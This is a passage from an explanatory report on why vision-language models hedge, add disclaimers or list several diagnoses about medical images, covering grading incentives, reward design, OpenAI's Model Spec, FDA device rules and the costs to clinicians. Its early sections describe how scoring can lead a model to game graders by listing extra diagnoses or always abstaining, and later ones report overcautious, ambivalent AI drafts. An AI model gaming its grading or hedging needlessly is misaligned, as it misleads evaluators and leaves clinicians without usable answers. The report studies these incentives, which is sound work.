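|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Pneumonia, atelectasis or hemorrhage | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a grader marks lists as wrong, adding a penalty for errors changes an unsure model's best reply from a guess to "I don't know." If the grader accepts any list that includes the correct diagnosis, a list is the best reply with or without the penalty, and the penalty makes a single guess worse than saying nothing. So penalizing errors without also deciding how to score lists could encourage a model to list more diagnoses.

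However, a model can list several answers without gaming the score. Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful reply in which its confidence is at least $t$. In the example, no single diagnosis reaches a threshold of 0.5, but "pneumonia or atelectasis" does, with a probability of 0.70. At a threshold of 0.75, the shortest list that qualifies has three diagnoses.

Most major tests accept only one answer, so they probably give models more incentive to guess than to list several answers. This fits the confident errors that Sadi and colleagues found and the invented findings that von der Stück and colleagues recorded. It fits less well with another result from Sadi and colleagues, whose models asked for more information or declined to answer on 33.7% of incomplete questions. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for either response, so some other part of the models' training probably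 encouraged them. Kalai and colleagues show what the scoring rewards, but they do not measure how much it affects any model's behavior.

### How judges and reinforcement learning treat several answers

The incentive to list several answers is probably stronger when an AI judge scores free text, because the judge has to decide whether naming the right answer among others is enough. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compare a reply with a reference can miss correct answers that are less specific than the reference or that give only some of several right answers. Judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

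None of these studies tested whether a judge scores "pneumonia" differently from "pneumonia, atelectasis or hemorrhage" when pneumonia is correct. Zou and colleagues found that judges favor replies that seem more informative, and a list may seem more informative than a single diagnosis. But a judge might instead mark a list down for failing to answer the question.

Reinforcement learning experiments show more directly that changing the reward changes how a model handles uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) explains that the standard reward for short factual questions gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a text model that rarely abstained, with a reward that also gave 1 for expressing uncertainty. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy on the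 questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

This reward makes abstaining the safest reply to every question, since it always earns the full point. The trained model still answered nearly half the questions and mostly abstained on ones it would have got wrong. In principle, a smaller reward for abstaining removes the incentive to always abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. Other methods reward a model for stating accurate probabilities, using scoring rules that give honest probabilities the highest average reward.

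A reward can also teach a model to list answers in a useful order. Suppose the right diagnosis earns 1 point in first place, half a point in second and a third of a point in third. In the X-ray example, listing the three diagnoses from most to least likely earns 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.62, and the reverse order earns 0.48. Unlike a rule that counts any mention, this one favors putting the most likely diagnosis first.

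*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (2025) trained medical text models with rewards designed for ranked lists. These models handled multiple choice, short text, lists and other answer formats better than models trained only on example replies. On a version of a medical exam in which several answers could be valid, models sometimes did not choose the exam's preferred answer but could still recognize valid ones.

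## Do company policies and medical-device law encourage caveats and lists?

Company policies and medical-device law both encourage caveats and lists to some extent, but neither explains much about how VLMs answer questions on medical images. OpenAI tells its models to leave definitive medical advice to professionals, but it also tells them to avoid needless hedging. US device law has favored lists over single answers in software that works from text, but software intended to analyze a medical image is a device whether it gives a list or a single answer.

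### OpenAI's rules for medical answers

OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules for model behavior as the Model Spec and trains its models to follow them. The October 2025 version has a "regulated advice" rule for medical, legal and financial questions. Under this rule, the model should give the user information but not definitive advice that is best left to a licensed professional. It should also add a short disclaimer, which can state that it is not a professional, recommend seeing one, or both.

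In one of the rule's examples, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing) breaks the rule. The approved reply first notes that dizziness has many possible causes. It then gives orthostatic hypotension as the typical explanation, lists some common causes, such as dehydration and certain medications, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.

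Rejecting the short reply is clinically sound, because nobody could confirm that diagnosis from one sentence. The approved reply is also better than a bare list, because it gives a leading explanation. But a model trained to prefer such replies might also open with "many possible causes" when a doctor asks about a radiograph.

The rule is a default that developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models, can explicitly override but users can't. On paper, a company making a tool for radiologists could switch it off, but a radiologist using ChatGPT could not.

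Other parts of the Model Spec discourage long and hedged answers. OpenAI tells its models to avoid excessive hedging, disclaimers and reminders that they are AI, because these waste time and may seem condescending to users. It also wants the direct answer first. When a user asks for the capital of France, a reply that begins with the country's location and culture breaks this rule. By the same standard, a reply to "Does this radiograph show pneumonia?" should not begin with a description of the heart and ribs.

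The model should express uncertainty when that uncertainty would, or should, affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when the stakes are high. By default it should use phrases like "I think" rather than percentages. In one example, a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The approved reply asks for the name of the medication. Replying "I can't answer that" or guessing ibuprofen breaks the rules.

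OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It gives them no numerical values, but invented ones show what the ranking implies. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1 points, and an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected scores are

$$\text{confident: } p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

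$$\text{hedged: } 0.8p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.3p - 0.5$$

With these values, a model should decline to answer when $p$ is below about 0.38, hedge when it is between 0.38 and 0.71, and answer confidently above that, so hedging every answer would be a mistake. To follow this rule, the model needs a good estimate of $p$, which it often lacks. The systems that Lotfinia and colleagues tested on chest X-rays had average confidence above 80% even when they were wrong, so they would state most of their errors without a hedge. The ranking also doesn't cover an answer that names three diseases, one of them correct.

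OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention the rule on regulated advice, although the August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### Written policy and actual behavior

A company's usage policy restricts what customers may do and is separate from its rules for the model. In late October 2025, OpenAI updated its usage policy, which bars people from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" without suitable professional involvement. The betting platform Kalshi then posted that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air*. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied that the restriction was not new and that the model's behavior had not changed.

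Models also don't follow their written rules perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) scored 16 models from six companies against their own developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some important ones, including the rule on regulated advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that newer models follow its Model Spec more often. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested models with 596 prompts covering every policy section, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the rules since it trained the older models. All the prompts were text, so the results don't show how well the models follow these rules when the question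 comes with an X-ray.

OpenAI has recently tried to make its models' answers shorter and less cautious. It announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer unnecessary caveats, and in May that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant would produce fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. The announcements include no measurements and don't mention medical questions.

### Disclaimers on medical images

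Policy should affect disclaimers more directly than any other part of a reply. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted disclaimers in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They submitted 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, three times each, to VLMs from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic, with questions a patient might ask, such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They also put 500 written medical questions to text models.

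The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years in their results are the models' release years. They searched the replies for statements like "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and reviewed them by hand. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so OpenAI's approved reply about dizziness would have none, although it satisfies OpenAI's own rule.

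The study reports that the average disclaimer rate for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 models to 1.05% in 2025 models. The 1.05% figure does not match the study's own results for individual models, some of which appear below as percentages of replies.

| Model and release year | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | 34.0 | 26.3 | 11.8 |
| Grok Beta, 2023 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 3.3 |
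| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024 | 57.2 | 54.1 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | 26.9 | 68.8 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The disclaimer rates for images in the four 2025 models average 10.4%, about ten times the published figure, which may have a misplaced decimal point. The same calculation for the text models gives 0.97%, exactly as published. The overall rate for images therefore probably fell by about half. Disclaimers had almost vanished from the newest models of three of the four companies, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still included a disclaimer in over two-thirds of its replies about chest X-rays, more often than Gemini 1.5 Flash had.

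GPT-4o's disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version. Sharma and colleagues could not determine which design changes caused the decline, because companies do not publish them. More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but they were often newer too, so accuracy may not be the reason. Disclaimers were more common on high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer.

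Other studies have found much higher rates. On hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's replies, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. Its definition of a disclaimer resembles Sharma and colleagues', so much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded or how the researchers accessed the models.

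*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of replies to text questions but only 28% of replies to questions with images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none with images, although each model answered only five such questions. If caution about medical images were the main reason for disclaimers, they should have been more common in replies to questions with images.

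A model can drop the disclaimer and still refer the user to a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that nearly all replies to highly urgent questions recommended professional help. Companies can also put a warning on the screen instead of in the reply, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's general notice to check important facts. Sharma and colleagues used the models through programming interfaces, so their counts would not include such a notice.

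Disclaimers can't explain most of the length of current answers, even for a model that still gives them often. "I am not a doctor, and a radiologist should review this image" is 12 words, while MedGemma's chest X-ray reports had a median of 275 words in the study by Lim and colleagues. That disclaimer would make up about 4% of a report of that length. Disclaimers also don't explain why an answer lists three diagnoses instead of one.

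### How US law came to favor lists

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

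1. Its developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
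4. It lets those professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The form of the answer matters for the third criterion, because FDA interprets "recommendations" to exclude a specific diagnostic output or directive. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the agency's 2022 guidance, which treated software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". A developer could therefore have avoided regulation by offering several diagnoses instead of one, provided the software met the other criteria.

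Adding "may" to a single diagnosis, however, would not have made the software exempt, because the 2022 guidance also treated a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease as a specific output.

FDA replaced this guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. Lists, ranked or unranked, still meet the third criterion. A single recommendation still fails it, but FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, describes this as allowing software that gives a single recommendation to count as "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger read it more narrowly, and the guidance's wording supports them, as a decision not to regulate something that is still legally a device, which FDA could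 reverse.

Suppose a tool for doctors suggests a diagnosis from symptoms and laboratory results, and meets the other three criteria. Another tool gives the same outputs after analyzing a chest X-ray. The table shows how FDA's guidance would apply to each.

| Output | Text tool, 2022 | Text tool, 2026 | X-ray tool, 2022 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | Device | Device, but not enforced if no other option is clinically appropriate | Device |
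| "Pneumonia, bronchitis or pulmonary embolism" | Exempt | Exempt | Device |

### Why a list does not exempt a VLM

The X-ray tool fails the first criterion whatever form its answer takes. FDA's definition of a medical image covers X-rays, scans, pathology slides and skin photographs. It also covers pictures taken for another reason if software analyzes them for a medical purpose, such as when it checks a mole in a holiday photograph for cancer.

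FDA illustrates this limit with pairs of similar products. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements for a product that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and that may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. FDA still oversees software that establishes a definitive diagnosis by analyzing medical images.

Another pair of products is even closer to what a VLM does. In the first, a radiologist reads the image and the software turns the findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis. FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for this product either. It does intend to enforce them for the second, in which the software also analyzes the image to produce the findings.

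The clearest example for multi-option answers is software that analyzes an abnormality in an image and gives "a prioritized list of possible diagnoses". FDA classes it as a device because it fails the first two criteria. FDA says software that determines whether a skin lesion is malignant fails the third criterion as well as the first two, because it gives a specific diagnosis. So a list satisfies one more criterion than a single answer, but the software must meet all four to be exempt.

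If software is a medical device, its developer must meet FDA's requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Device status does not make the software illegal or forbid it to give one answer. A company that intends its VLM to read X-rays would face those requirements whether the model wrote "pneumonia" or listed four diseases, so the exemption gives the company no reason to prefer the list.

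Giving a list of options doesn't keep software for patients from being classed as a device either, because the third criterion covers only recommendations to health professionals. FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although other policies may relax how FDA applies the rules.

### Intended use and what remains inference

All of this depends on intended use, the purpose for which a company offers its product. One example in the guidance is activity monitors, which may measure a person's body without being medical devices if the company does not intend or market them for a medical purpose. A general-purpose VLM may be similar, since it can describe an X-ray even if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis. None of FDA's examples is a general-purpose chatbot, so it is unclear from the guidance how the agency would treat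 one.

This gives developers a plausible motive to state that their models are not for diagnosis. They could do so with a disclaimer in each reply, but terms of use or an on-screen notice could do the same without making replies longer. Developers may also worry about lawsuits over bad advice, which are separate from device regulation.

The claim that any of these motives has changed how a model writes is an inference. The Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal harm among the company's goals, but its rule on regulated advice does not cite device law. It is also uncertain whether the 2022 guidance has encouraged lists. For legal reasons, a developer could have designed a text-based tool for doctors to give several options, but that would not show that the company that trained the underlying model did the same.

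The timing does not support a strong effect of FDA guidance on disclaimers. Disclaimers became rarer in models released between 2023 and 2025, while FDA's 2022 guidance stayed in force. OpenAI reduced caveats in March 2026, two months after FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations, but OpenAI attributed that update to user feedback.

Company policy also poorly explains LLaVA's average non-committal rate of 72%, the highest that McLaughlin and colleagues found. LLaVA is an open research model. It could have learned some of OpenAI's caution from the training examples that GPT-4 wrote, but those probably taught it little hedging.

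## What do such answers cost clinicians, and when is a list the right answer?

Long AI answers take clinicians time to read, and hedged reports often leave them without a clear next step. There is little direct evidence of other harm. Most trials have tested text-only AI, and none appears to have compared what clinicians do when given the same VLM finding in different forms, such as one diagnosis or a list. Most of the evidence on hedging comes from reports that radiologists wrote. A list is often the right answer to an open question about diagnosis, but rarely to a question about one disease.

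### Reading time

The best measurements of the effect on clinicians come from AI-drafted replies to patients' written messages, which involve no images. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues) examined 10,679 replies by 122 physicians. In the group that received GPT-4 drafts first, the median time spent reading rose from 26 seconds to 31. It rose from 25 seconds to 29 and then 32 in a group that received them later, and from 21 to 23 in a group without drafts. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, time spent replying did not change, and the replies became significantly longer. An extra five seconds per message is small, and would add up to about four minutes a day for a physician who answers 50 messages.

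Other hospitals have had similar results. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages and wrote faster when they did, but the extra reading time canceled out the time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and describes the time savings as inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

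*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) examined what doctors do with a long draft. Nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 patient questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing GPT-4o drafts. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, and those that began as drafts averaged 335. The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, mostly by cutting. One complained that the AI was "overly cautious and ambivalent" about whether a patient could swim, when the answer should be a plain no for the first month.

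Editable drafts cut the average time per answer from 52 seconds to 28, mainly because the doctors left most drafts unchanged. When they edited one, it took 50 seconds. The extra length of the AI-assisted answers may still have been useful, since other doctors rated these answers more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch.

An AI draft can save time when radiologists read images. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which radiologists took 19.8 seconds per chest X-ray with an AI-drafted report and 34.2 seconds without. With the drafts, they also detected several kinds of abnormality more often. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. A draft report replaces writing the radiologist would otherwise do, whereas a chatbot's answer usually replaces nothing. One of MedGemma's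 275-word chest X-ray reports would take over a minute to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, about twice as long as those radiologists needed for each X-ray without help.

Length does not seem to affect how experts rate answers. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had physicians review notes from 60 simulated text consultations. Notes by Google's medical system AMIE were much longer than clinicians' notes and took longer to read and edit, but length did not correlate significantly with quality ratings. Many of the physicians' edits shortened the notes, and editing did not measurably improve the diagnoses or treatment plans. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, which involved images, also found no meaningful link between length and experts'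 ratings of usefulness or safety. But experts who rate answers for a study read them to the end, which a doctor on a busy shift may not do.

### Findings that readers miss

The radiologist Paul McCoubrie writes in *The rules of actionable reporting* (2026) that busy clinicians can be relied on to read only the conclusion of a long radiology report. If the conclusion leaves out a key finding, the doctor who ordered the scan may never see it. A clinician could easily miss a pneumothorax in the same way if a VLM mentions it in the fourth sentence of an answer and ends with general advice. No study appears to have measured how often this happens.

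The closest evidence comes from a text-only trial in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which built test cases from questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists. 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. AI access improved the plans, but the physicians left out many appropriate recommendations that appeared in their chat transcripts. Plans that included all of these recommendations would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the AI's. The physicians may have overlooked this advice, disagreed with it or thought it too obvious to write down, so the omissions can't be attributed to length alone.

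Errors can also be harder to spot in very short answers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to non-medical reasoning questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning intact. Participants caught the error an estimated 25% of the time in short answers, 54% in medium-length ones and 31% in long ones. A longer answer gave readers more chances to notice that the reasoning contradicted the conclusion.

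This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The seven wrong answers were split across three length groups, so each group had only two or three questions, and some questions may have been harder than others. The longest answer had 150 words, so the experiment also can't show what happens with a 275-word report.

### Extra tests, delay and responsibility

A hedge can change what a doctor does next. In an example from the MIT News article *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, a doctor who reads "possible" pneumonia in a chest X-ray report may order a CT scan to check, while one who reads "likely" pneumonia may start antibiotics at once. By the same logic, a VLM that names pneumonia, a blood clot and a tumor could prompt three different tests, two of which the patient may not need.

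No study appears to have counted the tests that clinicians order because of a VLM's hedges or lists, but radiologists' reports give reason to worry about them. According to figures McCoubrie cites, radiologists recommend further tests in up to 30% of reports, and the doctors who receive the reports don't follow 20% to 50% of radiologists' recommendations. AuntMinnie's *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* describes a 2013 survey of 100 primary care physicians, whose most significant complaint about radiology reports was "too many recommendations", ahead of unclear language.

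Uncertainty can also lead doctors to treat instead of test. Westafer, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Diagnostic Uncertainty in Radiographic Imaging Reports for Pulmonary Embolism*, interviewed 42 US emergency and hospital physicians about CT reports that left it unclear whether a patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Most had no organized way of dealing with such reports. They often started blood thinners, which they saw as the cautious choice, and left further tests to whoever treated the patient next. Blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding, so starting them is not always safer.

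The physicians in these interviews were also reluctant to repeat a test because of time pressure and local habits, which suggests how a hedge could delay a diagnosis. The interviews don't show how often this happens or how long the delay lasts, and no study appears to have measured either for AI answers.

Some hedges are easy to overlook. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* gives the example "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level", which leaves open the possibility of a clot in the smaller arteries. A doctor who misses the last four words may be reassured and send the patient home.

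Hedging also leaves the decision to the reader. McCoubrie distinguishes it from an honest statement of uncertainty and quotes a definition of it as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". There is evidence that it doesn't even protect radiologists from liability. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) quotes a spoof article about a "master radiologist" who raises every known disorder and signs off with "Clinical correlation required". *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), which covered seven US academic centers, found that radiologists rated that phrase as more helpful than emergency physicians did.

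No trial appears to have measured this effect with a VLM, but it would probably depend on the user. A radiologist may know how to choose between pneumonia and atelectasis, whereas a general practitioner who asked for help may still not know which it is.

### How clinicians read "possible" and "cannot exclude"

Radiologists have argued about hedging for over a century, and one proposed remedy is to give each phrase a fixed meaning. Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues, in *How certain are radiologists*, describe a scale by the radiologists David Panicek and Hedvig Hricak:

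| Phrase | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | Over 90% |
| Suspicious for, probable | About 75% |
| Possible | About 50% |
| Less likely | About 25% |
| Unlikely | Under 10% |

Lakhani and colleagues had 54 radiologists rate 26 common phrases on a similar scale, from 1 (under 10%) to 5 (over 90%). "May represent" averaged 3.07 and "possibly" 2.77, so both meant roughly an even chance. "Not excluded" averaged 1.56, between "under 10%" and "about 25%", and the radiologists disagreed about it more than about almost any other phrase. A reader could take "pneumonia not excluded" as a warning when the writer meant that pneumonia was unlikely.

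Surveys disagree on how well doctors understand these reports when they receive them. Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, found that radiologists and emergency physicians at one institution gave similar meanings to 17 of 18 phrases. The exception was "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability than emergency physicians did. Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, surveyed 100 people and found that radiologists differed from the others on 10 of 36 phrases, including "probable" and "suggestive of".

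The seven-center survey helps explain the difference, because its two groups had similar averages for most phrases but answers within each group varied widely. A radiologist could mean 60% by "possible" while the patient's doctor reads it as 20%, even though the group averages are similar. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* therefore represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. "Maybe" and "exactly equal probability" both center on about 50%, but "maybe" has a much wider spread.

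Radiologists' phrases are also miscalibrated. According to MIT News's account of that paper, radiologists were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. A VLM that learned its phrases from radiology reports could pick up the same errors.

Some hedges are avoidable. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 983 CT reports on patients with suspected appendicitis and classed 152 (15.5%) as indeterminate. Two radiologists then reread those reports, without the scans, to work out what the writers had meant. They reclassified 33 as negative, including one that had said appendicitis "cannot be excluded". Only one of those 33 patients turned out to have appendicitis. So about a fifth of the indeterminate reports contained a usable answer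 that their wording had obscured.

The other 119 reports stayed indeterminate, and 53 of those patients (44.5%) had appendicitis. Because that is close to an even chance, firmer wording would have been misleading.

Standard wording does not always reduce uncertainty. The same study tested a scheme that assigned a certainty level from the width of the appendix and other signs on the scan. The scheme rated 46.1% of cases "possible" or "probable" with a 6-millimeter cutoff and 27.9% with a 7-millimeter cutoff. Only 12.5% of patients rated "possible" at the 6-millimeter cutoff had appendicitis, far below the 50% that "possible" means on Panicek and Hricak's scale.

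At the cancer center described in *Communication in radiology*, 86% of referring physicians supported a standard vocabulary, compared with about 69% of radiologists. McCoubrie notes that such vocabularies are still not widely used and prefers to explain the doubt in the report's conclusion, in the words a radiologist would use with a colleague.

### When a 15% chance is enough to treat

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Let $p$ be the probability of the disease, $B$ the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and $H$ the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. Treatment is better on average when

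$$pB > (1-p)H$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. Suppose a chest X-ray shows "possible" pneumonia and the true probability is 15%. For a frail patient who tolerates antibiotics well, the benefit might be 9 and the harm 1, which puts the threshold at 10%. Treatment then gains 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 on average, so the doctor should treat.

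Now suppose the only suitable drug is risky for this patient, so the benefit and harm are equal. The treatment threshold is then 50%. If benefit and harm are both set to 1, the expected value of treatment is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.7. The doctor should not treat, even though the X-ray, the probability and the word "possible" are all the same.

Short answers have this problem too. A model that always gives the more probable answer would answer "No" when the probability of pneumonia is 15%. That answer would be right for 85 of every 100 such patients, but a doctor who relied on it would leave the frail patient untreated. "Possible" is no better if the doctor reads it as 50% and gives the risky drug. "Pneumonia is unlikely, about 15%" would work for both patients, provided the model's percentage is reliable.

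Pauker and Kassirer extended the method in 1980 to include the option of a further test. Testing makes sense within a range of probabilities around the treatment threshold, where the result could change the decision. A follow-up scan for "possible" pneumonia may therefore be sensible for a patient whose probability falls within that range and wasteful for one whose probability is well above or below it.

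The thresholds also show why a doctor may need to know about less likely diseases. In the earlier example of an unclear chest X-ray, pneumonia was the best single answer at 40%, ahead of atelectasis at 30%, hemorrhage at 20% and a tumor at 10%. But a 20% chance of hemorrhage could be a good reason not to start a blood thinner, and a 10% chance of a tumor could justify another X-ray in a few weeks. The answer "pneumonia" omits both risks, while an unranked list of the four diseases makes hemorrhage and a tumor look as likely as pneumonia.

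However, most of the physicians whom Westafer and colleagues interviewed resisted percentages in reports about blood clots, and many were concerned that a percentage would leave them without a clear course of action. The objection is fair because a doctor needs a threshold as well as a probability to decide what to do.

### Categories that include the action

BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for breast imaging, solves this by attaching an action to each level of suspicion. These are the main categories in its fifth edition:

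| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not yet assessed | More imaging or earlier images |
| 1 or 2 | Normal or benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | Another look in about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Over 2% but under 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

Category 4 covers a wide range of probabilities, but a woman with a 10% chance of cancer and one with an 80% chance both need a biopsy. A report can therefore leave the diagnosis very uncertain and still make clear what to do. Under Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a 2% cutoff makes sense if the benefit of finding a cancer by biopsy is 49 times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy.

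Similar systems exist for several other organs, but they work only where doctors agree on the question and the next step. In breast screening, doctors look mainly for cancer. A hazy area on a chest X-ray could be one of a dozen conditions, each with its own treatment and threshold, so a single scale can't cover them all.

### The case for lists

Doctors often need a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. AI can help them write a better one. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, 20 clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases, presented as text. For each case, one clinician could use search engines and standard medical resources, and another could use those and the language model AMIE. The clinicians' top ten included the correct diagnosis 51.7% of the time with AMIE, 44.4% with only search and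 standard resources, and 36.1% with no assistance. AMIE's own lists included it 59.1% of the time.

This is good evidence that an AI system can remind doctors of diseases they hadn't considered. But a top-ten score gives full credit for a correct diagnosis in tenth place, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have treated more patients correctly.

A stricter measure is whether the correct diagnosis comes first. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomized 68 students to work on written cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of a rare blood-vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, compared with none of the others. Students have more to gain from such help than experienced doctors,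 so the effect would probably be smaller in clinical practice.

Results with qualified physicians are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement in patient care tasks. Both trials compared AI with no AI, rather than a list with a single answer, so they can't show how much of any benefit came from the list.

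Another argument for fuller answers is that leaving something out can do more harm than adding something wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on their text cases. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

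*IatroBench* (2026), another text-only test, scored harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice separately. The average omission score ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, whereas the score for wrong advice was below 0.5 for four of them and never above 0.61. However, the judge was Claude Opus, and an Opus model had the lowest omission score.

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reports a large study in which readers found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of their ratings of AI chest X-ray reports and false findings in 11.3%. Radiologists' reports had similar rates, at 17.8% and 9.7%. These rates don't measure how much harm the errors caused.

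The findings on omission support giving complete answers, but a complete answer isn't always long or a list of diseases. In Wu and colleagues' cases, many omissions were of follow-up or advice to the patient, and their scoring program often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. A reply that names four diseases but no next step would still have a serious omission, and so would a refusal. A prompt that encouraged completeness improved the general-purpose models' advice but made the specialized clinical tools' advice worse.

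A list is most useful when it is short, ranked and followed by the test that would best distinguish the leading candidates. Statistical methods can build lists that include the correct answer at a chosen rate, but these lists may be long when the model's uncertainty is high. FDA's more lenient treatment of lists from text-based software is a legal matter, not evidence that lists help patients.

### The risk of one confident wrong answer

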